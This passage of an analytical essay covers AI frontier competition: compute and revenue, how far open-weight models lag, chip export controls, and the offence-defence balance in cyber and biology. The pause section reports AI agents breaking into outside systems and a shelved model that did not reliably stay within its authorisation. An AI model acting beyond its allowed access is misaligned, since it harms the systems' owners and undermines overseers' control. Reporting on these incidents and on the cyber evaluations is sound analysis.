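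The size of Colossus 2 is also weak evidence about the models that were available when Epoch AI ranked it. A company with several smaller sites may have more compute in total than the owner of the largest one. A new data centre can't affect a model that has already finished training, so the capacity that xAI had in September 2026 could affect only later releases. A single large site does have an engineering advantage. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted by Lockwood, said the company had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one was big enough.

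Meta's Llama 4 is less of an exception than the company's wealth suggests. Maverick, one of the versions Meta released in April 2025, scored 12 points below the leader, but it was a small run. It used about a seventeenth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from the year before and still scored four points higher. Meta's methods had improved, but a small run with those methods was still far behind the frontier.

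The larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, is the real counterexample. Epoch AI writes that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute and didn't clearly outperform the best models from rival developers. In April 2026, a year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark, which was only about three points behind the leader. There is no public estimate of Muse Spark's training compute, so it isn't clear how much of the recovery came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

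Money seems to have brought both companies close to the frontier but not into the lead. The formal model predicts a strict ranking by budget. In the actual record, a large budget appears necessary to compete, but among companies that have one, methods, timing and choices about what to train matter a lot.

### Which compute predicts the lead

Developers use compute for final training runs, for the experiments that precede them, and for serving customers. Reinforcement learning uses compute in both experiments and final runs, since a developer has to test a recipe before using it in a final run. The three uses compete for the same chips, and some match the record of who has held the frontier more closely than others.

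The compute used in the final training run is a poor predictor of which company leads, at least for 2025, and so is ownership of chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, but only Google among them has led the index. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. xAI has never led the index, although it was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its compute before SpaceX acquired it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

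The compute that developers use is a better match than the number of chips their companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five developers used at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, however they obtained it. Google and Meta have enormous numbers of chips, but their frontier laboratories get only part of them. One Epoch AI researcher guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. The researcher also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide.

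The leaders use a lot of compute, but most of the world's AI compute is elsewhere. A company such as Microsoft or Amazon could in principle commit far more to training than it does. The performance effect favours those who spend on trying to advance the frontier, and having chips in a cloud business doesn't count.

Compute for experiments is probably the best candidate for predicting which developer leads, because developers find better methods by running experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, and less for final training runs and serving users. Experiments could also explain the performance of GPT-5, which combined a modest final training run with a rising research budget.

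The evidence isn't good enough to confirm this. The press has reported only OpenAI's spending in enough detail to separate research from serving customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that its estimates cover both. With five large users and three leaders, almost any explanation could fit. Causation may also run in the other direction, because investors and customers give money to whoever already has a good model.

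### How a lead can pay for itself

A developer with a strong model can charge for it and spend the revenue on compute for the next one. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. He calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold over the year.

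OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its current rate projected over a full year, was about $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026). In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. A source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Capital spending has risen too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported after their first-quarter results. That money pays for data centres in general, including those rented to other companies, so it doesn't measure spending on training. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

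This loop helps the leading group, but it doesn't necessarily keep the same company in front. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue is growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. At those rates, Anthropic could start with a third of OpenAI's revenue and catch up in about a year. Recent figures are too uncertain to say which company is ahead, but Anthropic has clearly closed most of the gap. A lead funded by revenue depends on customers, who can move to a rival with a better or cheaper model. Serving more customers also takes up chips that could be used for research.

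Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, makes the stronger claim that more compute leads to better algorithms, because finding them takes many experiments, and that the two advantages compound into a "durable lead". Models that assist with research would strengthen this effect. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since the paper argues for stricter controls on selling chips to its Chinese competitors. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments supports the claim that finding better algorithms takes many experiments. But "durable" doesn't describe competition among the American companies well, since xAI and Meta had plenty of compute and leading models stayed ahead for seven weeks.

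### Models that help build their successors

If models speed up AI research, the developer with the best model could improve fastest and widen its lead. Developers report that this use is growing quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It later estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% six months earlier, although its own models made those ratings. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

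These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes. If half the work on every project is coding, making coding instant would at most double the number of projects a researcher could complete. When code becomes easier to produce, people also write more of it for ideas that previously weren't worth testing, so the amount of code can rise much faster than the number of useful results. Thomas Kwa of METR makes this argument in more detail about Anthropic's figures, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

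The capability scores show no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The frontier rose at about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This is fairly good evidence against a dramatic acceleration in released models, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance may have prevented a slowdown. The scores also lag behind the research, because a method a developer discovers this month will reach the public in a later model.

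In an outside review, METR (2026) found the evidence for the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of model use that had problems with its sample size and framing, and METR's earlier research had found people's answers to similar surveys badly calibrated. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it.

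METR followed this with a separate assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months and considered the risk of faster acceleration significant. But its estimate was subjective, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That secrecy fits the idea that research methods help give a developer its lead, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring that lead.

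### The pauses of August and September 2026

Several developers slowed their work in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

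Two weeks is more than a quarter of the typical stay in first place. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about half a point in that time, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. A short pause could change which company is first but would make little difference to the group's advantage over everyone else. In this case, OpenAI still took the record on Epoch's index when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

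The next pause was broader. By 25 September, after another incident in a training run, OpenAI had said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

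A pause like this can weaken a lead, because stopping training delays the next model and shelving a finished one gives up the revenue it would have earned. The restriction on tool use also affects research, since an agent that can't run code or search files is much less help to the people building its successor. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

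OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, a few days before OpenAI's wider pause became public, so that pause can't explain why Opus 5.5 went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. A company that stops alone can expect to lose first place within weeks. This is one reason Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to coordinate its pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

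A developer can lose first place in public rankings without having weaker technology. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Epoch's index can rank only models it has scores for, so the public record becomes a worse guide to who is ahead as developers hold back more of their strongest systems.

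## How far behind the followers are

To measure a follower's lag, researchers find the first frontier model that matched or beat its score on a test, then count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index from Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first frontier model to score at least as well. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model at the end of 2026.

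The lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the same score, not the distance to the current best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). In June 2026 it scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. Nobody could know then how long an open-weight model would take to reach 60.

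Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the latest date when the frontier model wasn't significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the older frontier model. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

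The increase from three months to four is smaller than the effect of that choice about ties, so it's weak evidence that followers are losing ground. The average gap in scores rose only slightly, from about 7 points to 8. At the frontier's usual pace, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap can vary greatly with the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on Raschka's index. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it reached GPT-4's level on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, more than a year after GPT-4 did. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, ranked third on one coding benchmark and tenth on an index of practical agent work, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

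A trend on one index can also mislead. In June 2026, Dborin drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the main Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). He didn't take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's measure, which uses a different index from the same company.

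On a saturated test, the leader and the follower can tie near the maximum score, which makes the measured lag zero even if the leader has become much better at harder problems. But on hard tests, early models all score close to zero, so their order is mostly noise.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI accepts that its own estimate probably has this bias. But the gap measured on private benchmarks may be too large, because evaluators often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version.

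Results also depend on how hard an evaluator tries to draw out a model's ability. In one set of hacking tests, letting GPT-5.3 Codex use 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed raised its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Horizons on those tests have recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens raised the horizon by as much as about ten months of progress would. That is longer than the measured lag of the open-weight model GLM-5, which was 5.7 months.

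Test scores may not correspond to usefulness either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. RedMonk suggests comparing when models became good enough for practical work. It estimates that closed models reached that point in November 2025 and open-weight ones between April and July 2026, a lag of five to eight months.

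### The British study of hacking skills

Studying one skill closely also avoids some of these problems. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

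The second kind of test, a cyber range, is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with similar results on narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
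| Result on the range | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Price of a 100-million-token range run | $46 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85) | $1.19 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85) |
| Price per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

AISI concludes that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro must be more than seven months behind on the range, because it did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was already below the frontier when it came out.

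The narrowing is also less certain than the narrow-task results. AISI hasn't published the 2025 evaluations in detail, and the new range covers only two models. Neither comparison includes closed models released after February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and the study can't show how quickly open-weight models will match them.

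GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the range through step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them. It made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may slightly underestimate them.

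One range run with Opus costs about as much as 71 runs with V4-Pro. Repeated runs would help with a task that V4-Pro sometimes solves, but not with a step it can never complete. This comparison uses advertised prices, and actual costs may differ because AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models.

### Why Kimi K3 looked further behind

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model as significantly below the frontier. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models about 76%. The most serious outcome is running any code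 the attacker wants on the target. The leading models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

Because the frontier had just jumped, a model could score far below it and still be only a few months behind. Suppose a model released in July is slightly better than February's best model but much worse than April's. It is three to five months behind, however large the jump in April was. The two institutes also measured GLM-5.2 in these two ways, by time and by capability. AISI put it four to seven months behind, while CAISI compared it with the strongest closed American models of the time and called it "significantly less capable".

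The tests also differ in difficulty. Only eight of AISI's 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, whereas building a complete attack on a modern browser is difficult throughout. The evaluators also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same results. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

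The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another explanation. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, the model would have learned Claude's general skills without its hacking skills, because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking and the answers would have contained little of it. This is a plausible guess, but a lack of security problems in Kimi K3's own training would have had the same effect.

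Later results also suggest that open-weight models are further behind in some skills than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly that also showed a lag of about seven months.

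### A lag shorter than the budgets predict

Rearranging the lag formula from the formal model gives the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's, R = g^T. If effective compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year, a four-month lag means the leader has only 1.6 times the follower's effective compute. If it grows twelvefold, because spending triples as well, the ratio is 2.3. For a seven-month lag, the ratios are 2.2 and 4.3 respectively.

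According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A tenfold gap should put a follower 20 months behind at fourfold annual growth, or 11 months behind at twelvefold. To be only four months behind, followers must be getting about four to six times as much out of each dollar as the formula assumes.

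Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself. Anthropic's total includes the compute that serves its customers, which doesn't directly improve its next model. The lag is for whichever open-weight model is best, so it combines the successes of many companies, most of which are individually further behind. The lag is also measured only between released models, and the leaders may have stronger unreleased ones.

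Individual training runs show a similar pattern. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much compute as training GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

### What makes up the difference

Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. *Keeping up with the GPTs* applies this test to three ways of catching up.

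The essay predicts that leaders will find better methods at least as fast as followers, because testing ideas takes compute and leaders have more of it. Leaders also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Followers do have some advantages. Being short of compute gives them a strong reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek invented several. They can also take risks that would be too expensive in a much larger training run.

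Copying the leaders' methods takes fewer resources than discovering them. DeepMind at first revealed only the general design of its protein model AlphaFold 2, yet an academic team built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used about half the compute but scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Knowing that a goal is achievable also helps. After OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own within months.

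A follower that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed the need for research. Leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their weights.

Distillation is the most promising way for followers to catch up because it benefits mainly them. A fully trained model can generate large amounts of good training data, which a follower can get for the price of using the model. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and the essay estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens.

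Distillation has limits. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on particular tests without being as good in general, which would make followers look closer than they are. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

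The essay's rough conclusion is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. This effect is about as large as the difference that needs explaining. The agreement is encouraging, though both numbers are very uncertain.

Released weights also let one company start from another's finished model. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an account from people in the field that DeepSeek supplies a base model close to the frontier, which other Chinese developers then improve with further training. This is hearsay, but if it's right, one expensive training run supports several followers, and their own budgets understate the compute behind their models.

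It would also make the open-weight lag depend on a few companies' decisions to publish. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved in the same direction. If more developers kept their best models closed, the lag would grow even with no change in anyone's technical ability.

### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek-R1 unsettled the stock market in January 2025 because it seemed to match OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, assuming that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the additional training.

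One reading of R1 is that developers don't need large amounts of compute. If clever engineering can replace nine tenths of it, a big budget gives little protection against competitors, and the largest investors have wasted a lot of money. Later models provide some support for this reading. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months later, with about 1/86 of the estimated training compute. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so this comparison exaggerates Kimi's efficiency.

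The other reading is that R1 was an example of the access effect. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek released V3, the model it built R1 on, seven months later. By then, matching GPT-4o should have required less compute. If the requirement falls threefold a year, as in the lowest well-known estimate, seven months reduces it by a factor of 1.9. Scher's median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year gives a factor of 5, and his highest average, 60-fold a year, gives 11.

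So a tenfold saving in compute is at the top of the range that ordinary catching up could explain. DeepSeek was probably unusually efficient, unless the compute estimate for o1 is too high. But it was repeating something OpenAI had already shown was possible, and R1 was still 130 days behind on Raschka's index.

Later results favour the second reading. More than a year after R1, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind the leaders on AISI's narrow tasks and more than seven months behind on its range. If DeepSeek's methods had made large budgets unnecessary, the company should have caught up with the leaders or passed them by then. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so companies with far more compute could use them too.

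### Would tighter chip controls lengthen the lag?

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so American export controls on chips could affect the lag. In its policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic estimates that the American lead is several months or more and argues that closing loopholes could extend it to 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic also wants the US government to punish large-scale distillation. Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting chips in other countries. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the rules cover the sale of chips and not their remote use.

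Anthropic cites a study that estimates the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stricter controls. In the lag formula, that gap corresponds to a lag of 12 months at twelvefold annual growth and 21 months at fourfold, close to Anthropic's range.

However, some Chinese developers already face a compute gap of ten times or more and are much less than a year behind. If they kept catching up in the same ways, an elevenfold gap would leave them only about five months behind. The longer lead therefore depends heavily on stopping distillation and other copying, or on slowing the followers' growth. For example, if the leaders' effective compute grew twelvefold a year and the followers' grew eightfold, the lag would lengthen by about two months every year.

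Opponents worry that the controls push Chinese companies to find more efficient methods and build their own chips. Anthropic replies that these methods haven't yet made up for the shortage of compute, and it cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *Keeping up with the GPTs* agrees that the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but considers the outcome after that uncertain because China may learn to make better chips.

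The short lag doesn't settle the dispute over the controls, because critics can take it as evidence that they don't work, while supporters can attribute it to the compute and model output that have leaked past them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. If he is right, Kimi K3 is poor evidence of what Chinese companies could do under effective controls. Several of China's leading developers deny that their progress came from distillation.

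The policies Anthropic recommends would also serve its commercial interest by weakening companies that sell cheaper alternatives to its models and stopping them from learning from Claude. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it sells the chips. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI initially held back, as Anthropic did, but signed it a day later.

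By November, the United States had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Reuters reported that Zhipu AI had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the tighter rules and stronger defences against distillation could stretch the lag to nine months. The models available so far don't confirm that forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the main Artificial Analysis index, far below Claude Fable 5.2's 65, but Raschka's December measurement put it only three months behind. Any effect of the new rules on training should appear first in the models Chinese developers release in 2027.

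## The argument that the leaders can defend against weaker models

Until followers catch up, the leading developers have stronger models than the people who might misuse weaker ones, and they could use that time to prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, security tools that respond automatically to attacks by less capable models, and automatic detection of disinformation. Their argument has four premises:

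1. Large compute investors are the first to develop a dangerous capability.
2. The capability reaches other people only later.
3. In the meantime, the large investors have better models and more compute to run them.
4. With these advantages, they or the people they supply can put defences in place in time.

The performance effect mainly supports the claim that large investors will continue to have better models. Their ability to defend against weaker models depends on timing and on whether a better model makes a better defence.

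### Noticing the capability in time

For general-purpose models, the record of the frontier suggests that large investors usually get new capabilities first. But a developer may not know everything its model can do. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a CNAS report on AI and cybersecurity, describes how Google researchers improved language models' results on a test of finding software flaws by a factor of 20 by giving the models standard coding tools and letting them explore and correct their own mistakes. Tests without those tools would have badly underestimated the models. In the six days it had to test OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, METR substantially improved the model's performance and thought there was still a lot of room for improvement.

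Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Everyone with a copy could then use the capability at once, and the leaders would have no time to prepare. Published or stolen weights have a similar effect.

Even if the developer notices early, defences take time. Suppose a capability takes T months to spread after the leader first has it. Defenders are ready only if

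w + b + d < T

where w is the time the developer takes to notice the capability and warn people, b is the time needed to build a defence, and d is the time needed to get it into use. If T is five months, within the range AISI measured for hacking skills, then one month to notice, two to build and three to deploy is a month too long. The leader has the better model throughout and the defence still arrives late.

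The leaders' ability to defend depends on how large their lead is as well as how long it lasts. Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to be largest over individuals and much smaller over authoritarian states or irresponsible companies, which can train models close to the frontier. Open-weight models weaken the claim about individuals, because an individual can download a model that is only months behind the frontier, but would still lack the compute to run thousands of copies.

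### Better models and more copies

A stronger model may find a flaw that a weaker one would miss no matter how many times it tried. Large investors can also run more copies of a model at once, or run them faster.

The amount of compute each side has can matter even if both use the same model. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw on each independent attempt. An attacker with enough compute for ten attempts has about a 10% chance of finding it, while a defender with enough for 1,000 is almost certain to. This is why Pilz and colleagues think large investors could still provide useful defences near a performance ceiling. The ceiling limits what one copy of the model can do, but more copies can check more programs or watch more of a network.

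The advantage is less durable on any single task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* finds that its argument about bounded scores also applies to inference compute, so the benefit of extra attempts at a fixed task eventually runs out. In the example, an attacker who could make 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, and the defender's extra attempts would hardly matter. Extra inference compute should stay valuable for longer when there are always more tasks to do. Much of defence is work of this kind, but the paper leaves that case to future work.

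Running a model faster also helps defend against attacks in progress. Malicious software can spread through a network while people are still reading the first alert, and an automated defender could respond at the same speed.

### What happens when both sides invest more

These advantages are worth more in some fields than in others. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures it by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment an attacker needs to expect a given level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If an attacker needs to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the ratio is one third.

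Some earlier definitions treated this ratio as fixed, which implies that $6 million would overcome $2 million of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that it can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless if the attacker can walk around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in its successful invasion in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defence might have done notably better.

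Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws show the same pattern. When both sides invest little, further investment helps the attacker, who gets better at finding places the defender hasn't covered. Once the defender has covered nearly everything, further investment helps the defender. They think defence against drone swarms may follow this pattern, but missile defence probably doesn't.

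A simplified calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
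|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Better AI moves both sides down the table, so it could make attacks easier for years before it made them harder.

A better model improves the defender's odds, but perhaps by less than one would expect. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws and the attacker only 50%, the attacker still gets in 64% of the time. The defender has to find 99% to bring the attacker's success rate below 10%.

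These results depend on the two sides finding flaws independently. If the stronger model finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has nothing left to use once those flaws are fixed, even if the defender has missed many harder ones. Withers regards this as an important open question. Human security researchers vary enough that a weaker one sometimes finds what a stronger one missed, and the same could be true of models. Rivals who adapt American tools to their own methods might find flaws that American systems consistently miss.

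The number of flaws matters too. Withers writes that complex software, at least as developers write it today, has an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws. With 1,000 flaws instead of 20, the attacker in the example would still get in 63% of the time when both sides find 99.9% of them. Both sides may therefore have to invest much more before further investment favours the defender.

Defenders could bring it closer by writing software with fewer flaws. DARPA, the American military research agency, has a programme to automatically translate old code into a language that prevents many memory errors. Models could also help to prove mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw, which currently takes so much expert work that few projects attempt it. Such work may be a better use of the leaders' models than racing to find individual flaws, because it can remove whole categories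 of flaw at once.

### Software: the fix has to reach the user

The defensive argument is strongest for software. A developer can use a strong model to find a flaw, write a fix and send it to every user at little extra cost. Defenders can also pool what they know about attacks, while attackers often have to work in secret.

But a fix protects only those who install it. Publishing it also lets attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. Withers reports that attackers typically need days or weeks to turn a fix into a working attack, and that this time has been falling. AI could shorten it further. A weaker model that could never have found the flaw might still exploit it with the fix as a guide, so the leader's discovery could make users who are slow to install the fix less safe for a while.

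Installing every fix automatically would close this gap but create another risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computer systems around the world. A hospital or power company has good reason to test a fix before installing it, and attackers can use that delay.

Finding flaws is often not the main obstacle. In 2007, the nonprofit MITRE listed 13 types of "unforgivable" software flaw that were well known and easy to detect. Most of them still appear on its list of persistent weaknesses. A stronger model could help find and repair these flaws, but the software industry has long known how to avoid them.

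### Biology: a better model may not produce a cure

The defensive argument is much weaker in biology, because an attacker needs only one harmful agent that works, while a defender has to find a safe and effective treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. A better model might speed up the design of a treatment without shortening the other steps much, and it may be unable to find a cure at all.

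The premise that large investors reach dangerous capabilities first is also doubtful here. The protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train, roughly the amount of compute $1,000 buys at the start of the meek-models example. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools for biological design could play a crucial role in developing a weapon. A small group with the right data and skills might train such a tool before any large company thought to.

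A large investor could easily afford to train the same tool. But if data or laboratory work limits the results, its larger budget won't make its version much better. The investor may have a huge lead in general-purpose models and almost none in the specialised model that matters.

Some of the most useful biological defences don't require a stronger model. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even if the necessary knowledge is widely available. These measures restrict physical inputs, so they help against strong models as well as weak ones. They are a good reason to prepare early, but they do little to support the idea that the leaders' advantage in AI will protect everyone else.

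### Why a stronger defender might still lose

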